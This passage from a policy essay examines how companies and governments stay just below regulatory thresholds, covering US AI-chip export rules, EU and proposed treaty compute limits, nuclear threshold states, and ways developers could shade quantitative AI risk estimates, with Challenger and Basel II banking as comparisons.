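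Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip, scored just under 5,000 for processing and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second. Within about a month of the 2022 limits, Chinese suppliers were offering a substitute, the A800, which The Express Tribune reported had a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes a second. An Nvidia spokesperson quoted by Euronews (2022) said that the A800 "meets the U.S. Government's clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. Nvidia later made the H800, a similar version of its next chip, the H100. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* points out that the 2022 limits hampered supercomputers but never restricted the computing performance of individual processors. A chip with slower connections could lawfully match the H100's score of about 16,000, more than three times the processing limit.

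Whether this was gaming depends on what the rule was for. If BIS mainly wanted to hold back the largest groups of chips, the A800 partly served that purpose, since it exchanged data a third more slowly. If BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from training strong models, the limit failed. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, which performed close to the best American ones, on 2,048 H800s.

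### The rewritten rule of 2023

In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), published a year after the first rule, BIS announced changes that would "close loopholes". It dropped the data-transfer condition, which Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips to avoid, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Without that condition, the A800 and H800 both needed a licence because of their processing scores.

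BIS also added a new measurement, performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Export Compliance Daily reported that the agency was worried buyers would replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones of equal combined power. BIS required sellers of chips just under the main limits to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether to demand a licence. The figures below come from Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) and the market analysts at TrendForce.

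| Processing score | Performance density | Sale of a data-centre chip to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notification |
| 1,600 or more, but below 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notification |

Density is harder to design around than transfer rate, because a maker can lower it only by making the chip slower or larger. A chip scoring 4,700 would need almost 800 square millimetres of silicon to stay below 5.92, close to the largest single piece that factories can produce, and its seller would still have to notify the government. The second layer of limits therefore left makers much less to gain from staying just under the first. But they could also stay just under the second, because a chip scoring slightly below 2,400, with a density below 3.2, needed neither a licence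 nor a notification.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370 and had a density of about 2.9. It also had faster memory than the H100, and BIS had set no limit on memory speed. Fast memory matters more for running a model than for training it, and running models was becoming a larger part of the work as companies built models that reason at length before answering. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory or connection speeds. The government began granting those licences a few months later.

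The broader limits also covered products that nobody thought of as weapons. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* calculated that the GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, scored 5,280. Nvidia released a slightly slower version of that card for China too. The case for calling this gaming the rule is weak, since slower cards for video games don't obviously threaten the rule's purpose.

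A rule's start date also works like a threshold, because buyers can stockpile before it. When companies complained that BIS had given them no time to prepare for the first rule, BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would also have given Chinese buyers six months to stockpile equipment. The problem would be worse with a negotiated treaty, because companies would know about it years in advance.

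### Raising the line, and renting across it

A company can also get its products below a threshold by persuading the government to raise it. After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, an improved version of the H100. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* describes the H200 as six times more powerful than the H20.

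BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January. BIS would now consider applications case by case for chips with a processing score below 21,000, more than four times the old limit, and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It attached conditions that make it much harder to design a chip for the gap:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
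- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The exporter must explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.

These conditions rule out a chip made specially for China, like the A800, at least for anyone who wants the lenient review. They also make a chip's closeness to the limit weaker evidence that its maker designed it to fit. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's account, puts the H200 at 15,832 and AMD's rival MI325X at 20,800, which is within 1 per cent of the limit. AMD cannot have designed the MI325X to fit this rule, because the rule covers only chips already on the market. BIS names the MI325X in the rule as an example of what it meant to allow, so the agency probably set the limit just above that chip.

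The lenient policy had mixed results. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), but stopped shipping them without explanation. Beijing had been restricting imports to help its own chipmakers, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

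Chinese companies had meanwhile found that they did not need to import chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that data centres there rented computing time to Chinese firms that could not lawfully buy the hardware. This appeared to be legal. The 2023 rule barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but did not make clear whether renting counted.

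In November 2026 BIS issued a rule against this practice. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to computing power with a total processing score above 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. Data centres that already provide more have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

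BIS anticipated that an operator might divide a large contract among several sites, so it counts capacity across "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The new limit still allows a lot of computing. By rough arithmetic, 750 H100s running continuously at half their top speed would perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for extra duties, in about ten months.

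BIS also claims that the 2023 wording had prohibited such rentals all along. This is the purpose-based reading that the Tokyo lawyer admired in Japan's tax authority. It discourages companies from relying on gaps, but it also punishes those that, with some justification, took the published text at face value. National Law Review also reports that when BIS dropped a separate set of rules in 2025, it said it would not enforce restrictions that would have limited such services to China.

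This history covers four years of one government's rules, which is too little to show how often limits fail. BIS didn't need inspectors to discover the A800, the H20 or the data centres in Malaysia, because companies advertised the chips and customs figures recorded the imports. BIS still took a year to respond to the A800 and about three years to clarify the rules on renting. An international body that needed its members' consent for each change would probably be slower.

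### Compute thresholds

Developers respond the same way to limits on training computation, which apply to a total that builds up over months, in several stages. A developer first trains a model on a huge body of text and then refines it, often by having it attempt problems and rewarding good answers. Suppose the first stage uses 0.9 × 10^25 operations and the second uses 0.3 × 10^25. The model exceeds the EU's threshold only if both stages count.

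The EU's AI Act sets its threshold by the cumulative computation used for training, and an explanatory passage includes refinement and the generation of artificial training data. The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, its term for large-scale danger, and places extra duties on the developer, who may argue that the model poses no such risk. A developer that stops just below the threshold avoids these duties automatically, but the European Commission can still impose them on its model or change the threshold.

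To count related work together, regulators must decide which work is related. Many companies start from another developer's published model and may not know how much computation went into it. In guidelines published in 2025, the Commission decided that a company that modifies such a model normally takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used for the original. This sensibly spares small firms, but it also creates a second threshold that companies can stay just below.

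A limit on training computation doesn't count the computation a model uses after training. Without exceeding the limit, a developer can let a finished model work longer on each question, which often improves its answers. Better training methods also weaken a fixed limit over time. If the computation needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model trained at the limit in the third year could match one that would have needed nine times as much computation in the first.

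*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) tries to account for this kind of evasion. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, as a likely cause of human extinction. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need, and the paper treats a limit that is too high as far worse than one that is too low. DeepSeek's R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations, would exceed the proposed limit.

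The proposal anticipates that models trained at 10^24 operations will be much more capable by the time such a treaty takes effect, so the parties could change the figures. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods. This is probably the hardest provision to enforce, because a new method may exist only in a few people's heads, and the proposal relies on interviews and whistleblowers as well as counting.

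The draft backs up the count with a limit on equipment. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 H100s provide. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at half their top speed they would take about two weeks to reach the threshold for approval but about four years to reach the ban. A developer could still stay below the thresholds on paper by splitting its work among many small sites, but it would have to hide the sites as well as the records, and hiding them would be a clear violation.

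Lowering a limit makes it harder to enforce. Smaller runs need fewer chips and attract less attention, so inspectors must watch more places, and more of the people they watch are doing harmless work. A tenfold cut would close some gaps but make the rest harder to detect. This is partly why the draft ties its low limit to close tracking of chips. Without that tracking, a limit as low as 10^24 would be difficult to defend.

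### The nuclear threshold state

Governments can stay below a line as a long-term strategy. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) defines a threshold state as one that could acquire a nuclear explosive within roughly three to six months of deciding to. Such a state aims to reach this position without unequivocally breaching the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It has a plan for finishing a weapon quickly, and it uses that possibility to deter enemies or extract concessions, even if it never builds one.

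Iran is the best-known example. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons designers prefer about 90 per cent. In a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran accepted a cap of 3.67 per cent. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran openly exceeded the cap from 2019 and began enriching to 60 per cent in 2021. Enriching uranium takes much less effort as purity rises, so a state that has reached 60 per cent has already done nearly all the work of reaching 90.

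Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said no other country without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to such levels. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no maximum enrichment level, and Iran maintained that it was not making a weapon. Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's nuclear programme, compared the position to having made a car's engine and gearbox, and said each part served its own purpose.

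In June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations because it had failed to account for nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities that month, and both fought another war against it in 2026. As of July 2026, Levite and Dalton counted Iran among the states that other countries had stopped before they obtained a weapon. They think some governments will conclude from the war that a threshold position offers too little protection and that they need a weapon, while others may decide that even approaching the line is too dangerous.

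They doubt that anyone could ban threshold status, for political, legal and technical reasons. They propose instead that states near the line should accept heavier obligations to be open about their activities and reassure others that they will go no further. The notification tier in the American chip rules similarly places more requirements on sellers as their products approach the limit.

An AI treaty could produce threshold states too, and they could cross the limit much faster. A government could comply fully with a compute limit while keeping 100,000 H100s busy with permitted work. At half their top speed, those chips could perform 10^24 operations in under six hours. A real training run would take longer, since it needs preparation and chips are hard to coordinate perfectly, but other governments would have far less time to react than the three to six months that a nuclear threshold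 implies. Scher and colleagues propose continuous inspection of the chips themselves, and they hope that engineers can later build tamper-resistant monitors into the hardware.

### Innocent reasons for being below a line

Japan has been able to separate plutonium since the 1970s and could probably build a nuclear weapon within months, but Levite and Dalton found little public evidence that it plans to. They call this latency, meaning that a country accumulates relevant abilities through peaceful or other programmes without intending to create an option for weapons. An inspector who looked only at Japan's technical capacity might not be able to tell it from a threshold state, because threshold states are defined partly by their intentions.

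AI developers also end up below limits for reasons unrelated to them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Its researchers thought OpenAI had found it more worthwhile to expand the refinement stage of training than to enlarge the first stage again. If a treaty had capped training computation somewhere between the two models, GPT-5 would have looked like a model designed to stay under the cap, with less total computation, more of it in the later stage, and better performance. Yet commercial reasons explain OpenAI's choice well enough.

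A model just below the line is more suspicious if models rarely land there by chance. Suppose an agency reviews 100 models, and the developers of 10 have deliberately kept them in a narrow band just under the limit. If 10 per cent of the other 90 fall in the same band by chance, it contains 19 models, only about half of them placed there deliberately. If only 2 per cent do, about 85 per cent of the models in the band were placed there deliberately. These figures are invented, and no agency has real ones for AI. Statistical tests for an unusual cluster just inside a limit need many more cases than the few leading developers can supply.

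Other evidence can show whether a company deliberately stayed just below the limit. The A800 closely resembled the A100 but was slower on one of the two measurements in the rule. Nvidia released it to customers in China, where the rule applied, as the rule took effect. Without the limit, Nvidia would have had no commercial reason to make the chip. For a training run, inspectors could ask for the developer's plans from before the limit and for the experiments that led it to change them. If Epoch's account is right, GPT-5 would probably pass such an inquiry.

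Proof that a company deliberately stayed just below a threshold does not establish that it gamed the rule. Nvidia designed both the slower RTX 4090 and the A800 to stay below a limit. To call either one gaming, the agency must also show that the product still does what the limit was meant to prevent. For an AI model, this means assessing what the model can do, regardless of the operation count.

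## Bringing a risk estimate under a numeric ceiling

A numeric ceiling applies to a developer's estimate of risk, rather than to a chip score or an operation count. The developer can lower the estimate by making its system safer or by changing how it calculates the risk, and an inspector who sees only the result cannot tell which it did.

### From a chain of events to a probability

Analysts who build a risk model estimate the probability of each step toward a harm from data where they can and from expert judgment where they cannot, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains. If the harm requires every step, they multiply the probabilities, and they add the results for different scenarios, or routes to the harm.

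Suppose the ceiling is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a developer's analysts have modelled a harm that occurs only if five things happen. All the figures are invented.

| Step | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attempts the harm during the year | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The attempt relies on the AI system | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The system's safeguards fail to stop it | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| The attacker completes the remaining work | 0.25 | 0.125 |
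| Nobody intervenes in time | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| **All five** | **1 in 1,000** | **1 in 32,000** |

The first estimate is ten times the ceiling and the second is less than a third of the ceiling, although the system is the same. Yet a reviewer would struggle to reject any one of the changes. If asked why the safeguards now fail in 20 per cent of cases instead of 40, the analysts could point to a more favourable test. For the other steps, nobody has data good enough to rule out a figure half as large as the earlier one.

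The analysts could have brought the total down to the ceiling by cutting each figure by 37 per cent. If they had described the same events in ten steps, cuts of 21 per cent would have been enough. A more detailed model can therefore look more careful while making the distortion in each step smaller and harder to notice. A reviewer who approves the steps one at a time can miss their combined effect, as can a government that judges each small move towards a red line separately.

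Multiplying probabilities can also give too low an answer when each one is accurate. Suppose one attacker in five is highly skilled, and that skilled attackers always complete both of two difficult steps while the others complete neither. The probability of completing each step is 0.2, and the probability of completing both is also 0.2, because the same people succeed at both. An analyst who treats the steps as unrelated will multiply 0.2 by 0.2 and get 0.04, a fifth of the correct figure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists several statistical methods for linked quantities, but an analyst has to notice the link before using them, and one who wants a low figure has no reason to look for it.

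### Choices before and after the multiplication

Analysts choose which scenarios a risk estimate includes, so a developer can lower the estimate by leaving some out. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* aims to map every route by which a model could cause harm, but since nobody can yet do so, Koessler and colleagues suggest that risk models may at first concentrate on a few key scenarios. This advice is sensible, but a developer could use it to justify the omissions. If three routes to a harm each carry a risk of 4 in 100,000, the total is over a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, and dropping any one of them brings it under.

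They must also decide which harms to attribute to AI. Koessler and colleagues start from the legal test of whether the harm would have occurred without the model. They think a ceiling could be limited to harms that stem directly from developing, deploying or using AI. It would then cover an attack by a malicious user but not the effects on workers who lose their jobs to AI. They admit that the boundary is blurry and would need clear rules.

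The choice of baseline can matter more than any of the probabilities. Where AI makes an existing danger worse, Koessler and colleagues think a ceiling should usually apply to the added risk, but they found it unclear what baseline to measure that risk against. Suppose the yearly probability of an attack is 10 in 10,000 in a world without AI, 12 in 10,000 with the models already on sale, and 12.5 in 10,000 once a new model is added. The added risk is 2.5 in 10,000 compared with a world without AI, which exceeds the ceiling, but 0.5 in 10,000 compared with the models already on sale, which complies. A company that compared each new model only with its previous one could add 0.5 in 10,000 five times without ever exceeding the ceiling.

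A developer might go further and count the models it expects competitors to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company could then behave recklessly, partly because it assumes the others will.

The analyst also chooses the period that the estimate covers. The risk from a model may be 1 in 20,000 in its first year and 1 in 5,000 in its third, as people learn to use it and long-running projects approach completion. An analyst who counts only the first year will report a figure under the ceiling.

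Analysts also choose which experts to ask and how to combine their answers. Suppose nine experts put the risk at 1 in 50,000 and a tenth puts it at 1 in 100. The median, or middle answer, is 1 in 50,000, well under the ceiling. The mean is about 1 in 1,000, about ten times the ceiling. Some analysts would instead use the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten answers multiplied together, or about 1 in 27,000 here.

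When nine experts put a risk at 1 in 50,000 and a tenth puts it at 1 in 100, the ordinary mean is the right choice if each expert is equally likely to be correct, because a one-in-ten chance that the risk is 1 in 100 is a risk of 1 in 1,000. But the mean lets one eccentric expert decide the outcome, so an analyst can make a decent case for the median, which is 1 in 50,000. The analyst can also get 1 in 50,000 with any method by leaving the tenth expert off the panel.

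### The chance that the estimate is wrong

All these calculations assume that the model behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a risk report gives the probability of a disaster on the condition that its own argument holds, while a decision-maker needs the probability overall. The two are related as follows:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

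Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The reader should then put the risk at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

The same correction puts the developer's estimate in the five-step example over the ceiling. If the model has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 5 per cent if it were, the second half of the formula comes to 5 in 10,000, five times the ceiling. Even if the developer reduced its calculated risk from 1 in 32,000 to zero, the total would still be over.

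A 1 per cent chance of error is a modest assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of them if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. Retractions give only a lower bound on the error rate, since many flawed papers are never withdrawn. Another study found errors, mostly from rounding and copying, in about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper about the safety of particle colliders, suggests allowing for something like a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance that a safety assessment is mistaken.

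Analysts can make mistakes in the arithmetic, the model or the theory behind it. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They understood the physics and knew the stakes, but the reaction they missed produced most of the energy. An AI risk model that leaves out a route to disaster has the same defect.

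Long arguments are especially likely to contain a mistake. One analysis of an American particle collider took about 30 steps to conclude that the machine had less than 2 chances in a billion per year of producing a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Ord and colleagues calculated that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give the whole argument a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions for billions of years, but if it had not survived, nobody would be here to notice. When they corrected for this, the risk still came out below one in a trillion a year, so a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean that the machine is dangerous.

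A second team assessed the same danger at the same collider. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, the team first put the risk at less than 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions and called this a comfortable margin. After a critic pointed out problems with the analysis, the team restated the bound as 1 in 50,000. Nothing suggests bad faith, but the bound fell tenfold within one assessment without any change to the collider.

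Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument can mean the true risk is lower, but argue that when an estimate is already tiny, almost any alternative is higher. Some critics fear that this reasoning would rule out every activity, since any safety argument might be wrong. A second, independent argument reduces the problem. If two independent arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the extra risk in the example falls from 5 in 10,000 to 5 in a million. Physicists did something similar for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, using three arguments that each applied if the previous one failed. AI developers would find this difficult, because two risk models that rely on the same experts and tests are likely to share mistakes.

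Ord and colleagues set aside deliberate fraud, and developers can game their correction. It requires two new numbers, and they concede that the hardest to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. A developer that puts this risk at 0.5 per cent instead of 5 per cent adds only 5 in 100,000 to its estimate, and the total of about 8 in 100,000 falls under the ceiling. If drafters want the correction to constrain developers, they would have to set both numbers themselves.

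### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. If management's estimate were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

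The disagreement was partly about which evidence to count. A range safety officer had examined nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the shuttle's boosters, and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care could bring the failure rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and instead of using the record they assumed that NASA's care with a crewed vehicle made the probability of success "necessarily very close to 1.0".

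Feynman collected four estimates of the risk that the shuttle's main engines would fail. An independent engineer advising NASA, who had the least at stake, gave the highest estimate, 1 or 2 in 100. Engineers at the NASA centre responsible for the engines said 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, and NASA management said 1 in 100,000.

Feynman also showed how the safety criteria had gradually loosened, with a reason given for each change. The original rule appears to have been that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the period NASA wanted to certify. Inspectors then applied the rule to individual parts, because so many had been replaced. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, the limit became the running time at which the earliest crack had appeared, with no factor of two. The final argument was that only a completely broken blade should count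 as a failure, and by that definition none had failed.

NASA similarly misjudged the rubber booster seals whose failure destroyed Challenger. Hot gas had eroded seals on earlier flights to a third of the depth at which they would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. A mathematical model appeared to support the officials, but it was a curve fitted to scattered data, and actual erosion could easily be twice what it predicted.

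The shuttle eventually flew 135 times and was lost twice, about 1 in 70, so the engineers were much closer. The case shows that people inside one organisation can produce estimates a thousand times apart for the same machine. It is weaker evidence that people shade estimates to satisfy a rule, because no regulator had set NASA a ceiling and Feynman thought officials had fooled themselves.

### Banks that estimated their own risks

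That evidence comes from banking, where banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers fail to pay. Older rules required the same proportion of capital for a loan to a company whether the company was financially strong or weak. Basel II, an international agreement that took effect in Germany in 2007, let a bank use its own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed.

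Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied what happened next. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, the 45 that adopted the new method accounted for about half the loans. These banks had to switch gradually, because supervisors had to approve the models for each group of loans, and a bank had to have used a model internally for at least three years first. For several years, therefore, the same bank held some loans whose estimated risk determined how much capital it had to hold and others whose estimated risk did not.

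When a company borrowed from two of these banks, both estimated the chance that it would default within a year, but sometimes only one bank's estimate affected how much capital it had to hold. Behn and colleagues found that the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that did not, for the same company in the same year. For a typical borrower, the lower estimates reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

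They also compared the estimates with actual defaults. Among the quarter of loans that the banks rated safest, the average reported probability of default was 0.06 per cent, but the actual default rate was 0.53 per cent. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76 per cent.

The tenfold gap probably overstates how much banks deliberately lowered their estimates. Any group of loans picked for having low estimates will include many whose estimates are too low by chance. But if chance explained the whole gap, the loans that banks rated riskiest should have defaulted less often than predicted, and they defaulted 1.2 times as often as predicted.

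Several other findings suggest that banks underestimated risk on purpose. Banks charged higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates, as if they knew the risk was greater. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower estimates for the same company than better-funded banks did. The underestimates were concentrated in loans made after the reform. When a bank moved an existing loan to the new method, the loan's estimate changed little, probably because a sudden cut would have caught supervisors' attention.

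Behn and colleagues consider more innocent explanations. A bank whose model is too optimistic about a company will offer it the best terms and win its business, so the loans made will tend to carry optimistic estimates even if nobody lowers them on purpose. They cannot rule this out, although the interest rates suggest that the banks were aware of the risk. They stress that their paper is not about outright fraud. The banks had discretion and used it in their own favour. The supervisors who had approved the models did not stop them; they were checking hundreds of models one at a time and could not see the interest rates.

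A reduction of 22 to 29 per cent can threaten a ceiling if it is applied to each step in a chain. Five such reductions lower the total by a factor of about 3.5 to 5.5, and ten lower it by a factor of at least 12, enough to bring 1 in 1,000 under 1 in 10,000. AI developers may understate risk by more than the banks did, because the banks knew that supervisors could later check their estimates against actual defaults. On the other hand, the study covers only Germany from 2008 to 2012, and the banks saved money on every low estimate, whereas a developer gains nothing from lowering its figure further once it is under the ceiling.

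### How recent AI models handle the same choices

Researchers have begun to publish quantitative models of AI risk. They had no ceiling to meet, and their choices are easier to see than a company's would be. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), among the most explicit of these, selects a set of attack scenarios and uses threat reports and past cases to estimate the risk of each if attackers made little or no use of AI. It then estimates how much AI would increase each part of the risk. This "uplift" is measured from a world almost without AI, the more demanding of the baselines in the earlier example.

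*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, explains that models of this kind separate the uplift into four parts: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the damage done. The models convert a system's scores on two standard tests of hacking skill into values for these quantities. Experts make this conversion by judgment because no formula for it exists. An analyst who lowered all four values by 20 per cent would reduce the estimated total damage by 59 per cent if the attack had one step, and by more if it had several.

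The cybersecurity researchers acknowledge that they had limited expert judgment to draw on. Nine specialists took part in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own, but it covered only one scenario. For the other scenarios, the researchers experimented with language models as stand-ins for experts, and a single specialist checked all of the results for implausible values. One specialist reviewed each of the baseline models. This is reasonable for exploratory research on a small budget, but it would fail as a check on a company with an interest in the answer, because every value in the right-hand column of the five-step table is plausible.

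The final step is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a value for each quantity from the range the experts thought possible and recalculates the total. This produces a spread of possible risks, which is far more informative than a single figure. But the ceiling must be compared with one point in the spread, and if the treaty does not say which, the developer can choose between the mean and the median after seeing both.

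*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* adds that experts have biases too. For instance, they may overrate a danger because a recent failure was in the news. An honest analyst should correct for such biases, but a developer can also cite them selectively to discount the experts who gave high figures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes the whole field as "still in its infancy", and there is not yet an accepted practice that a developer's choices would visibly depart from.

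### Outside assessors, divided chains and official estimates

Koessler and colleagues warn that a ceiling may encourage companies to produce "artificially low risk estimates". When a system's release depends on the estimate, everyone working on it knows that a high figure could block the release. The calculation is uncertain and subjective enough for a company to get the result it wants, and it makes that result look rigorous. If regulators use ceilings only to help set capability thresholds, the incentive is weaker but still present.

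They also propose requiring more assessors, from more varied backgrounds and from outside the company. This would make it harder to leave out the tenth expert in the earlier example, but it does little if the company picks the assessors, pays them and hands them a finished list of scenarios. A company could also consult several firms and return to the one that gave the lowest estimate. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the assessors itself and requiring every estimate to be submitted, including those the company disliked.

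Another safeguard is to divide the estimate by stage. A company would ask different assessors how much a model increases the risk at each stage of a biological attack (coming up with the idea, acquiring the material, multiplying it, preparing it and releasing it), rather than asking each of them about the whole attack. Someone who sees only one stage cannot tell how close the total is to the ceiling, and so has less reason to nudge the answer.

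But the company still draws up the stages and combines the results. Separate assessors are also poorly placed to notice links between stages, as in the example of the skilled attackers, and they can share a bias without knowing the total. If five assessors who want to help the client each estimate 37 per cent too low, they will reduce a risk estimate of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000 without speaking to one another.

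The third remedy is for regulators to examine the company's estimate in detail or to make their own. The regulator may have information that the company lacks, since governments hold intelligence about who wants to carry out attacks and how vulnerable their targets are. Companies know what their systems can do and how customers use them, so neither side can make a good estimate alone.

Checking the work case by case also takes a great deal of effort and expertise. AI companies mostly govern themselves, whereas the nuclear industry has a mature system for this checking. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* explains that national regulators decide how much risk is acceptable, operators have to prove that their plants comply, and inspectors audit the plants regularly. American operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 a year and update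 their analysis as new information emerges.

Behn and colleagues doubt that official models would have solved the problem in banking. Supervisors were already heavily involved, and once a model becomes a rule, banks adapt to it, which makes the model less accurate whoever wrote it. An official estimate would also not be neutral if the developer's home government had its own reasons to game the treaty. In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) note that national bank regulators weigh financial stability against the competitiveness of their own banks.

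Ord and colleagues recommend a procedure that would help with this. One team tries to make an objective assessment, a second team tries to show that the danger is real, and the two criticise each other's work over several rounds. In a treaty, the second team could include experts from other member states, who would have no stake in the developer's success, though they might benefit from its failure. Companies and governments would also resist showing a rival's experts how their most advanced systems work.

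### Prescribed assumptions

Regulators can also take away some of the choices. A treaty could specify the scenarios every estimate must include, the baseline, the period, the use of the mean, and a fixed allowance for the chance that the model is wrong. It could also set minimum values for the steps. Banking regulators took a similar approach in 2017 when they revised Basel III, the successor to Basel II. They raised the minimum probability of default that a bank's model may use, gave more detailed instructions for estimating the rest, and limited how far a bank can use its own models to lower its capital requirement below the standard method's. When Behn and colleagues wrote in 2021, major jurisdictions had not yet implemented these reforms, and banks were lobbying against them.

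Suppose the AI ceiling came with a rule that no step may have a probability below 0.2. Three of the developer's five revised figures would rise to 0.2, and the total would be 4 in 10,000, back over the ceiling. But the developer could then split one step into two and assign 0.2 to the new one, bringing the total to 8 in 100,000, under the ceiling again. To prevent this, the regulator would have to prescribe the steps in the chain as well as the minimum probability.

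The prescribed minimum would also disadvantage honest developers. It would raise the original, unshaded estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, twice the analysts' best judgment. A developer whose safeguard failed only once in a hundred attempts would get no more credit than one whose safeguard failed once in five. Developers would then have little reason to build the better safeguard, unless the rule allowed lower figures on strong evidence. Such an exception would bring back arguments over what counts as strong evidence.

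Fixed assumptions also go out of date, as compute thresholds do, and the parties would have to agree on each revision. Governments would argue over the numbers when drafting the treaty, each knowing which of its companies a given assumption would stop. But those arguments would happen openly and once for everybody, whereas analysts who choose their own assumptions can pick different favourable ones in every submission.

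Behn and colleagues now favour going further, with simple rules such as a leverage ratio, which requires capital in proportion to a bank's total lending, regardless of estimated risk. The nearest equivalent for AI is a limit on training compute, which needs no risk model, but developers can stay just below it.

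## Lines that can only be checked by estimate

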